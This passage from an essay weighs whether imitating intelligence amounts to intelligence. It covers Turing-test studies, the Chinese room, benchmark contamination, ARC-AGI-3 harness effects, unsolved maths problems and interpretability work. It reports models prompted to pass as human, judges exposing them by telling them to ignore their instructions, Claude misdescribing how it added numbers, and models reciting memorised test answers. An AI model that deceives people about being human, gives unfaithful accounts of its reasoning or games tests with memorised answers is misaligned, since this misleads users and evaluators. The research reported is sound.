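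A sceptic can reply that we know more about other people than what they say. They have brains like ours and learned to speak much as we did. That is a fair reason to infer more from a person's words than from a machine's, but it does not show that the machine can't think.

Turing also predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Later writers often treat this figure as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was part of a separate prediction, not the criterion itself.

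### The Chinese room

In his best-known argument, from 1980, Searle grants that a machine could pass the test. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols by their shapes, copies out the symbols the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are writing to a Chinese speaker.

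1. The man follows the program and gives perfect answers in Chinese.
2. He does not understand any Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, since it also only matches symbols by their shape.
4. So running the program is not enough to understand Chinese.

According to the main objection, the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the understanding belongs to the whole, including the rules and the notes he makes. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that he would then have a second system running in his head, whose knowledge he could not use when he spoke English.

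The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that the reasoning behind the Chinese room would also imply that Chinese speakers don't understand Chinese, since no single neuron or brain region understands anything. This is a good objection to reasoning from the parts to the whole. It doesn't show that the room understands, and Searle could accept it, because he believed that brains produce understanding through their biology and not by running a program.

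The story also makes the room seem much simpler than it would have to be. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion weights and uses nearly all of them for each token. A man who did one multiplication a second would need more than 2,000 years to produce a single token. It is hard to have reliable intuitions about what such a system would understand.

Even if Searle is right, his argument does not limit what machines can do, because he stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are perfect. If the room worked fast enough, a hospital could use it to interpret for Chinese-speaking patients. Someone who accepts his argument can therefore still expect machines to do every intellectual job that people do.

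### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the test with hardly any processing. Programmers would write down every sensible conversation that fits within the length of the test. Whenever the judge typed something, the machine would find a stored conversation that began in exactly the same way and print its next line. Its replies would always make sense, because people had thought of them all in advance. Block said that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, so the right behaviour does not guarantee intelligence.

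The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose that a conversation is 100 words long and that 1,000 words are possible at each position. The number of entries is then

$$1{,}000^{100} = (10^3)^{100} = 10^{300}$$

The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms, so even with one entry on every atom, the table would need $10^{220}$ universes. It becomes too large for a single universe at the 27th word. Most of those word sequences are nonsense, but the table would be too large even without them. With only ten sensible choices at each position, it would have $10^{100}$ entries.

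Block's claim was about what is possible in principle, so the size of the universe does not refute it. In 2007 the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted that behaviour alone cannot rule out a lookup table, but he added the condition that the system's storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Because physical limits restrict storage, any real machine meets this condition if the test is long enough. A machine that passes such a test must therefore generate its replies in a more compact way than a table does, and Shieber argued that this would be strong evidence of intelligence.

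His argument rules out Block's machine as an explanation of how any real system passes, but a compact method can still be narrow. A pocket calculator can multiply about $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers without storing any of the answers, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. A system that passes might also combine a general method that is only fairly good with a large store of common exchanges, and so do much better on ordinary questions than on unusual ones.

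Language models could be like this. Gilestro calculates that Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text came to at least 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. His estimate is cautious, since 15 trillion tokens at three bytes each would come to 45 terabytes. The model cannot have stored all that text word for word, but Gilestro accepts that it can still have memorised particular passages and test questions. He adds that compression, which zip programs also do, doesn't by itself amount to understanding.

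### Language models in Turing's game

Jones and Bergen (2026, first released in 2025), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then had to choose which was human. Conversations lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages.

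Some models received only background information and brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out keywords and uses simple rules to turn them into replies. In a later experiment, every conversation lasted 15 minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

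| System | Instructions | Minutes | Judges who took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 5 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Brief | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Brief | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | Rules only | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Brief | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | Rules only | 15 | 17% |

Judges would pick a perfect imitation over a real person half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, which means that it fitted their idea of a person better than the real people did. Jones and Bergen note that people also differ in how human they seem, so judges could pick one person over another more than half the time.

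ELIZA's score is a problem for the view that the test measures intelligence. Judges identified it correctly 77% of the time overall, and the online workers only 73% of the time, so a program that follows simple rules nearly met the figure in Turing's prediction. Some judges thought it was the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

Most judges did not test the machines' intelligence very hard. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate judges were those who typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, not how intelligent it is. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would.

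Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, criticise the design of the five-minute experiments because participants switched between judging and answering and earned nothing extra for a correct verdict. In the paper's own study, some judges talked to one machine for two minutes. Others talked to a machine and a person side by side for five minutes and earned a bonus for a correct verdict. Against a model with a persona, the first group was right 44% of the time and the second 71%. But each group had only 30 to 40 judges, and the model had 1 billion parameters, about 1/400 as many as the Llama model in Jones and Bergen's experiments. Rahimov and colleagues also describe a study by Sharon Temtsin and colleagues, with no time limit on conversations, in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, 97% of the time.

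A Finnish team expected a model to do worse at imitating a person in a less familiar language and culture. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that judges in 36 games were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. This is consistent with guessing, but the sample is small. If judges could spot the machine 60% of the time, a result this even would still occur in about one experiment in five. Speech seems harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified 73% of spoken dialogues correctly.

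Current models, given suitable instructions, can pass for people in short typed conversations with ordinary judges. Jones and Bergen suggest running the test with conversations of several hours, with judges who are experts in AI or psychology, and with payment for correct answers.

### From a finite test to every situation

The slogan that a perfect imitation of intelligence is intelligence refers to a system that behaves intelligently in every respect, or is functionally equivalent to an intelligent person. Any actual test covers a limited number of situations, so the weakest part of the argument is the inference from passing the test to behaving intelligently in every situation.

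Suppose that a system goes wrong in a fraction $q$ of the situations that a test draws from. If the test consists of $n$ independent trials, the chance that it exposes no mistake is

$$(1 - q)^n$$

A system that fails in one situation out of a thousand will get through a hundred trials without failing about 90% of the time. Testers would need roughly 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail. In a job with 10,000 decisions a day, it would fail about ten times a day.

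Repeating a test gives more evidence only about the situations the test can include. Small talk with strangers does not include running a company through a recession or designing an experiment in a new field, so a model could pass a million five-minute chats without revealing much about whether it could do either. Distribution shift causes the same problem in training.

Even within those chats, the models that passed were not equivalent to people. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, took 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute experiments and asked software to pick the human in each. The original judges were right in 55% of these pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI text, in 89%. The newer models may have had an advantage if their training data included text that the older ones wrote. Even so, the conversations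 contained differences that most of the judges missed. Rathi, Bergen and Jones note in *Judging the Judges* that the merit of the test depends on how well the judge can tell people from machines.

However, these differences do not show that the models lacked any ability. An interpreter with a strong foreign accent is easy to tell from a native speaker but may still translate perfectly. AGI only has to do the work about as well as skilled people do, even if people can tell it is a machine. A defender can therefore drop the demand for perfect imitation, but still needs evidence from a much wider range of tasks than conversation, including unfamiliar problems, and from what researchers find inside the models.

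### What a fluent answer is evidence of

We often make a similar leap with people. An engineering student who clearly explains why bridges need expansion joints can probably also spot a missing joint in a drawing, or guess what a very hot summer would do to a bridge without one. Examiners rarely test all of these abilities, because people who have one usually have the others.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that the same inference fails for language models. A person's fluent and relevant sentences about a subject imply that the person understands it, because people have few other ways to produce such sentences. A model has trained on an enormous number of sentences written by people who understood their subjects, so it may be able to produce similar ones without the abilities a person would need to write them.

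Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the difference clear. Let $C$ mean that the speaker has the wider ability and $F$ that the speaker gives a fluent answer:

$$\frac{P(C \mid F)}{P(\text{not } C \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid C)}{P(F \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

Suppose a student is as likely as not to have an ability, and that a student with it gives a fluent answer 90% of the time, while a student without it does so only 5% of the time. A fluent answer then raises the odds that the student has the ability from even to 18 to 1. If a model without the ability could still answer fluently 60% of the time, and the other assumptions stay the same, a fluent answer raises the odds only to 1.5 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same answer can be much stronger evidence of ability in a student than in a model.

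Benson-Tilsen's argument, unlike Searle's, bears on forecasts because it concerns capability. It gives a reason to distrust one kind of evidence, but that reason gets weaker as the task moves away from anything in the training text. If a model can also find the missing joint in an unpublished drawing, the examiner no longer has to infer that ability from the explanation.

### An absence that nobody could detect

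Some critics don't dispute what a model can do but still deny that it is intelligent. Gilestro calls this the mimicry trap. His main example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as "agency without intelligence". In Gilestro's reconstruction, Floridi argues that intelligence requires processing meanings, and that language models process only the formal structure of text, so they have no intelligence. If both premises are true by definition, no experiment could count against the conclusion.

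Gilestro thinks that if two systems do the same things in every situation, and nothing inside them explains a difference in ability, then saying that one of them lacks "real understanding" adds nothing to the explanation of what they do. He appeals to Ockham's razor, the principle that an explanation should not include more things than it needs.

Gilestro finds the same pattern in older disputes. Thomas Jefferson denied that Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who wrote accomplished classical verse, was a poet, and nothing she wrote could have changed his verdict. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments, not the moral situations. He gives another example from his own field, insect behaviour. Bumblebees that watched another bee roll a ball to a target later used a ball closer to the target than the one they had seen it move. Sceptics still called such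 behaviour reflexive.

Gilestro asks sceptics to say what would change their minds. Their answer has to describe a test that someone could run, apply the same standard to people and animals, and stay the same after the results come in. This is a reasonable demand, and several sceptics already meet at least part of it. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed material. LeCun expects models that learn from text alone to fall short in the physical world. People could observe both failures, so arguing that an undetectable lack of intelligence is meaningless does not answer these sceptics.

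Gilestro also accepts that facts about how engineers built a system are relevant evidence. He imagines an existing language model arriving on an alien probe, with nobody knowing how it was made, and suggests that many people would then be readier to call it intelligent. He sees this as a sign of bias, but grants that it need not be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen's argument explains why it need not be, since knowing that a model trained on trillions of human sentences gives us another explanation for its fluency, which we would not have for the alien machine.

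The argument from emptiness is weaker for consciousness, and Gilestro does not apply it there. Each of us knows that we are conscious without having to observe our own behaviour, so it makes sense to ask whether a machine that behaves exactly like us also has experiences, even if no test of its behaviour could answer the question. The slogan therefore does little to settle whether such a machine is conscious, but this does not affect what the machine could do.

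### People make things up too

Critics of language models often point out that they match patterns and invent facts. Defenders reply that people do the same. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why they had chosen it.

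In an earlier version of his paper, Gilestro gives a more dramatic example from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. When researchers showed the word "walk" to the right half of one patient's brain, the patient stood up and began to walk. The left half, which controls speech, had not seen the word. When the researchers asked why, the patient said, "I wanted to get a drink."

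These examples refute the claim that a system which makes things up cannot be intelligent, since by that standard people would not be intelligent either. The same reply applies to the claim that pattern-matching rules out intelligence, because human brains rely on it heavily. But this reply gives no positive reason to think that a particular model is intelligent, since a faulty calculator also makes mistakes.

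The comparison also does not show that people and models make the same mistakes, or make them equally often. The shoppers were wrong about their own motives, an error that rarely stops anyone from doing a job. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent court case may lose the client's case. Most lawyers know when they are unsure they remember a case correctly, and they look it up.

How often a system notices its mistakes can matter more than how often it makes them. Consider a job with 100 steps in which any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. A worker who gets 5% of the steps wrong and never notices will succeed about 0.6% of the time ($0.95^{100}$). One who makes as many mistakes but corrects nine out of ten of them will succeed about 61% of the time ($0.995^{100}$).

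## How current models handle unfamiliar problems, and what is found inside them

Developers train language models on trillions of tokens, which may well include a published exam question and its answer. To find out whether a model can do more than repeat or adapt what people have written, testers need problems whose answers were secret, or did not exist, when training ended. They have used newly invented games, unsolved mathematical problems and unpublished research questions. Other researchers look inside models to see how they arrive at their answers.

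### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming ability, had problems with both its answers and its marking. It consists of 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. A model receives the description and the code, writes a change, and passes if the changed program passes the project's own tests. The best models scored about 80%.

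In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed. Landgrebe and Smith report that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description, and that some tests rejected correct repairs. This can happen when a test requires a function name that the description never mentions. The audit also found contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in the training data. Models from several developers could reproduce some of the official repairs from memory.

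Faulty tests make a model look worse than it is, while contamination makes it look better. About 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are flawed. If passing those takes luck or knowledge of the official repair, an honest programmer could score at most about 84%, and a model that scored 90% would probably be remembering answers. OpenAI chose to review problems that a model had failed, so the share of flawed problems among the other 362 is probably lower.

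In one experiment that Landgrebe and Smith describe, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess it. A wrong option does not follow from the question, so the models had almost certainly been trained on the test. But a review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects every kind of such contamination in every kind of model.

Landgrebe and Smith also point to SWE-bench Pro, a later test that uses some private code. Leading models scored roughly 23% on it at its release, while similar models scored over 70% on the older test. They acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the drop. They conclude that a high score on a public test is weak evidence of general ability. That seems right, but it does not imply that models fail on new problems.

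### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designs tests on which memory should not help. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces 135 small computer games, of which 110 are private. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to get there. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each level builds on the ones before.

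The score for a level depends on how many actions the player used:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the number of actions the median successful person needed and $a$ is the number the model took. If people needed 10 actions, a model that took 20 scores 25% for that level, and one that took 100 scores 1%. A model can earn a small bonus for beating people on a level, but it cannot score more than 100% for a game. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that matches people on the first two and then gets stuck scores $(1+2)/15 = 20\%$.

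The foundation says humans can solve all the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it on their first attempt. It does not mean that an ordinary person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score at 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

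Earlier versions of the test, in which the player had to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, were less secure than the foundation had hoped. Developers could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the test's number code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt had never mentioned it. The foundation therefore made the private games in the new version different from the public ones.

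When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second one. A harness is the software around a model. Here, it passes the model each new picture of the game and determines what the model can remember.

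### What the harness changed

In July, OpenAI investigated why its models did so badly on games that looked simple. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, had access to its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

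OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised the record when it grew too long, as OpenAI's products do. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways on the private games, at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
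|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's weights are the same in every cell of the table. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning and a good memory than with maximum reasoning and a poor one. It could work out nearly all of the games when it kept what it had learned, so most of its failures on the standard harness came from losing track of that information.

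Other harnesses have raised scores by adding human knowledge of the games. Researchers who had seen three of the public games built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness that OpenAI designed for Astra only manages memory, so added human knowledge doesn't explain the 99.9% score. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, more than three times the official result, but this claim deserves less trust because the company was testing a product it is promoting.

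The harness also affects how fast progress appears to be. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's score on that harness was still eight times Sol's, and OpenAI released the two models within months of each other.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should solve the games on the standard harness. A defender can answer that a person who forgot every thought between moves would also do badly, and that customers use the whole system, not just the weights. The second answer seems right if the standard is functional equivalence. But a summary of one game doesn't make Astra better at the next, so this kind of memory is not continual learning as people do it.

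With OpenAI's context management and maximum reasoning, Astra beat the median successful person on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when they solved a game. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried.

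These results count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on constantly renewed material. They could answer that each game has fixed rules, so it contains a recurring pattern for a machine to find. ARC Prize says that the games are far simpler than the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on many similar games, which would make the private ones more familiar than they look, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

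The games also provide little evidence about LeCun's objection, which concerns the physical world. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* included scores on a new robotics test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. The organisation calls the test a research preview and is adding harder tasks, so it's too early to conclude much from it.

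### Problems nobody had solved

No training data contains the answer to an unsolved mathematical problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems whose answers mathematicians already know. Astra did far worse when the research organisation Epoch AI tested it on unsolved problems.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access and must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

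Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, spending over $220,000 in all, and it solved three more problems, for a total of five. It succeeded in all six attempts at one problem and all four at another, while 172 attempts at problems other than those five failed. So Astra could solve a few of the problems but not most of them, rather than having a small chance of solving each one.

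The test is harder than ordinary mathematics because the proofs must be written in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier solved a different Erdős problem in an 18-page proof, and translating that proof into Lean took 1.2 million lines. The 3% score may therefore understate how often Astra can find an argument. It is also not low by human standards, since most professional mathematicians would probably solve none of the 68 problems if given three days for each.

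Solutions have come quickly since then. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI on 6 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had tried about 4,000 problems and solved at least 372, or about 9%. Only 127 of the solutions came with proofs that a computer could check, and OpenAI did not identify the problems on which the model failed. The blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the model mostly worked from a single standard prompt, so people gave it little help with individual problems.

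On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with an internal version of Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. The proof is about 17 million lines long, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands it.

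According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which relied on a technique that fails for whole numbers. He says he replaced that technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it supplied. By this account, a person chose the direction, but Claude could not have copied the steps from an existing proof of the hypothesis, because there was none.

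djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls the leading systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. Even if that is too strong, these proofs refute the claim that language models can only retrieve answers people have already written. A sceptic can still say that the models recombine known techniques. Human mathematicians do that too, but some of them also create new theories and decide which questions are worth asking.

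### Problems without a checker

Mathematics suits these systems unusually well. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in March that models that reason at length can automate a field if their training covers it thoroughly and their answers can be checked exactly. It considers the need for such thorough training a weakness, because human reasoning does not depend on knowing a field so well.

Exact checking can contribute a lot to solving unfamiliar problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, according to *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) on the Russian site iXBT. It proposes a proof in Lean, receives any errors that Lean finds, and tries again. The researchers later gave the nine solved problems to a much simpler agent that only alternated between writing and checking. It also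 solved them all, though the hardest cost more. The successes clustered in areas where mathematicians had already translated much of the background into Lean.

Most research has no such checker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

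Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, and the authors may have judged the agents' results partly by how closely those results resembled the authors' own. Both models are also older than Astra. Still, the difference between the engineering and the research is what we would expect if the foundation's argument were right. An agent can use a computer to check whether its code runs, but not whether an experiment answers an interesting question.

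### Puzzles that get longer

Another way to test for memorised answers is to take a familiar puzzle and make it bigger. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes

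$$2^n - 1$$

moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The rule for choosing the next move never changes, so someone who understands it can in principle solve the puzzle at any size.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved small versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. Many sceptics took this as proof that the models only imitated reasoning.

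The design had weaknesses. The models had to write out every move without an error, and a model that gets 99.9% of moves right will complete all 1,023 only about 36% of the time ($0.999^{1023}$). The researcher Alex Lawsen pointed out in a published reply that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these, the model had to take six or more pairs of people across a river in a boat for three, under rules that make this impossible, and the scoring counted every answer as a failure. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He later said he had written the reply partly as a joke, and he overestimated how many tokens the full solutions need, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

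One of Apple's results is harder to dismiss because long outputs cannot explain it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong within about five moves in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen fewer river-crossing puzzles because they are rarer on the internet. One would expect this difference from a system that relies heavily on familiar cases.

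Later systems overcame the length problem. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They asked a small language model for one move at a time and chose among several answers by vote. But they supplied the strategy, so the result shows reliable execution but doesn't show that the system could find the strategy itself.

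Astra can supply the strategy too. When ARC Prize tested it in a harness that let it run code, it wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would move. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no such tools, so the comparison with them is unequal. But Astra did write working solvers for unfamiliar games, which critics of the 2025 models said those models could not do.

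### How researchers look inside

A network could reach the same correct answer through a general procedure or through a large collection of narrow rules that happens to cover the question. A general procedure should keep working in new situations, while narrow rules may not. Researchers often can't tell which one a network is using from its behaviour alone, but they can record its activations, the numbers that its units produce as it processes an input.

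Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program, to read a particular fact from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, although the network may not use it. A stronger method is to change the activations and see whether the output changes as the proposed explanation predicts.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network they called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. A probe could read the state of most squares from its activations. When the researchers altered the activations to represent one disc as the other colour, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. So a network trained only to predict the next item in a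 sequence had built a model of the situation behind the sequence, which some critics of language models had doubted was possible.

In 2024 other researchers studied how the network works out the state of the board. They found many units that follow narrow rules, such as turning over the disc on one particular square if the last move and a few neighbouring squares fit a pattern. The network had a correct general representation of the board, but it computed that representation using a large set of special cases.

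### Two-step reasoning, addition and counting

Language models are harder to study because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic dealt with this by training a second network to reproduce the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its units are called features, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features influenced which others, then tested these links by changing activations in Claude itself.

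Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and those, together with features for naming a capital, led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with California activity, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude had therefore found the state first and then looked up its capital, and the second step worked with a different state. The researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised association contributed to the answer.

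Claude's method of addition differed from the one children learn. For 36 + 59, one path in the model estimated the total as near 92. Another handled only the last digits and had in effect memorised that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together the two paths produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That explanation, learned from human text, did not match the method it had used.

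This is a set of narrow rules, but it covers far more cases than it stores. There are 100 possible pairs of last digits and 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so the memorised part is much smaller than a lookup table of every sum. The same last-digit features were also active when Claude had to predict the year of a journal volume, which involves addition without an explicit request to add. There is therefore no sharp line between a general procedure and a collection of rules, and the important question is how many new situations the rules cover when the network combines them.

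Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found something closer to a single procedure in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to keep count of the characters. They found that it stores the count as a position along a curve in the space of its activations, with similar counts close together. It represents the line width in a similar way and compares the two to estimate how much room is left for the next word. The method works for lines of different widths, but inserting certain symbols often used in computer code disrupts the count.

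These studies cover a few abilities in an old and fairly small model. Lindsey and colleagues said their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they could explain may also be the tidier ones.

### Good predictions without the law

The clearest evidence for narrow rules comes from an experiment with planets. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the next positions of planets very accurately, including in solar systems it had not met before. Newton explained such orbits with one law:

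$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The gravitational force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it further on a small number of known forces and then had it predict others. A network that already contained the law should have needed only a few examples. Its predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that matched them, they found a meaningless one that changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

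So a network can predict well without having found the underlying law, even when the law is simple and the data are perfect. This is a problem for defenders who argue that a model must understand the world because it predicts text about it so well, and for LeCun, who expects systems trained to predict the physical world to learn its laws. But the experiment shows this for only one network trained on one task. People also predicted the planets' movements well for centuries before Newton, and Johannes Kepler accurately described the orbits without knowing the force behind them.

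A network whose weights hold many narrow rules might still state a general rule in text and then apply it, a possibility that the experiment did not test. While Astra played the ARC games, it wrote notes that described each game's objects and rules in a compact algebra of its own. Such notes can mislead, as Claude's account of carrying the one did. But Astra's scores fell sharply when the harness discarded parts of its record, which suggests that the model was using what it had written.

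## How fast AI has improved and what extrapolating five years gives

The best score on the ARC games rose from almost nothing to well over half within six months. Many defenders of machine learning care more about this kind of change than about any single result. Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic who lists several measures of AI capability that have grown exponentially and adds that "extrapolation of such trends suggests very short timelines". Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

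1. AI capability has grown at a steady exponential rate.
2. It will keep growing at that rate for another five years.
3. Five more years of such growth are enough to reach AGI.
4. So AGI will probably arrive within about five years.

Whether growth continues depends on money, computing power and how much research AI can automate. But even if growth continues, extrapolating to AGI requires a measure that has grown steadily and a known level on it that corresponds to AGI. The ARC games can't provide such a measure, because their scores stop at 100%.

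### How METR measures a time horizon

The measure that defenders cite most often comes from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. METR calculates the horizon as follows:

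1. Its staff write self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that marks the result. There are now 228.
2. Skilled professionals, typically about four per task, attempt each one against the clock. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
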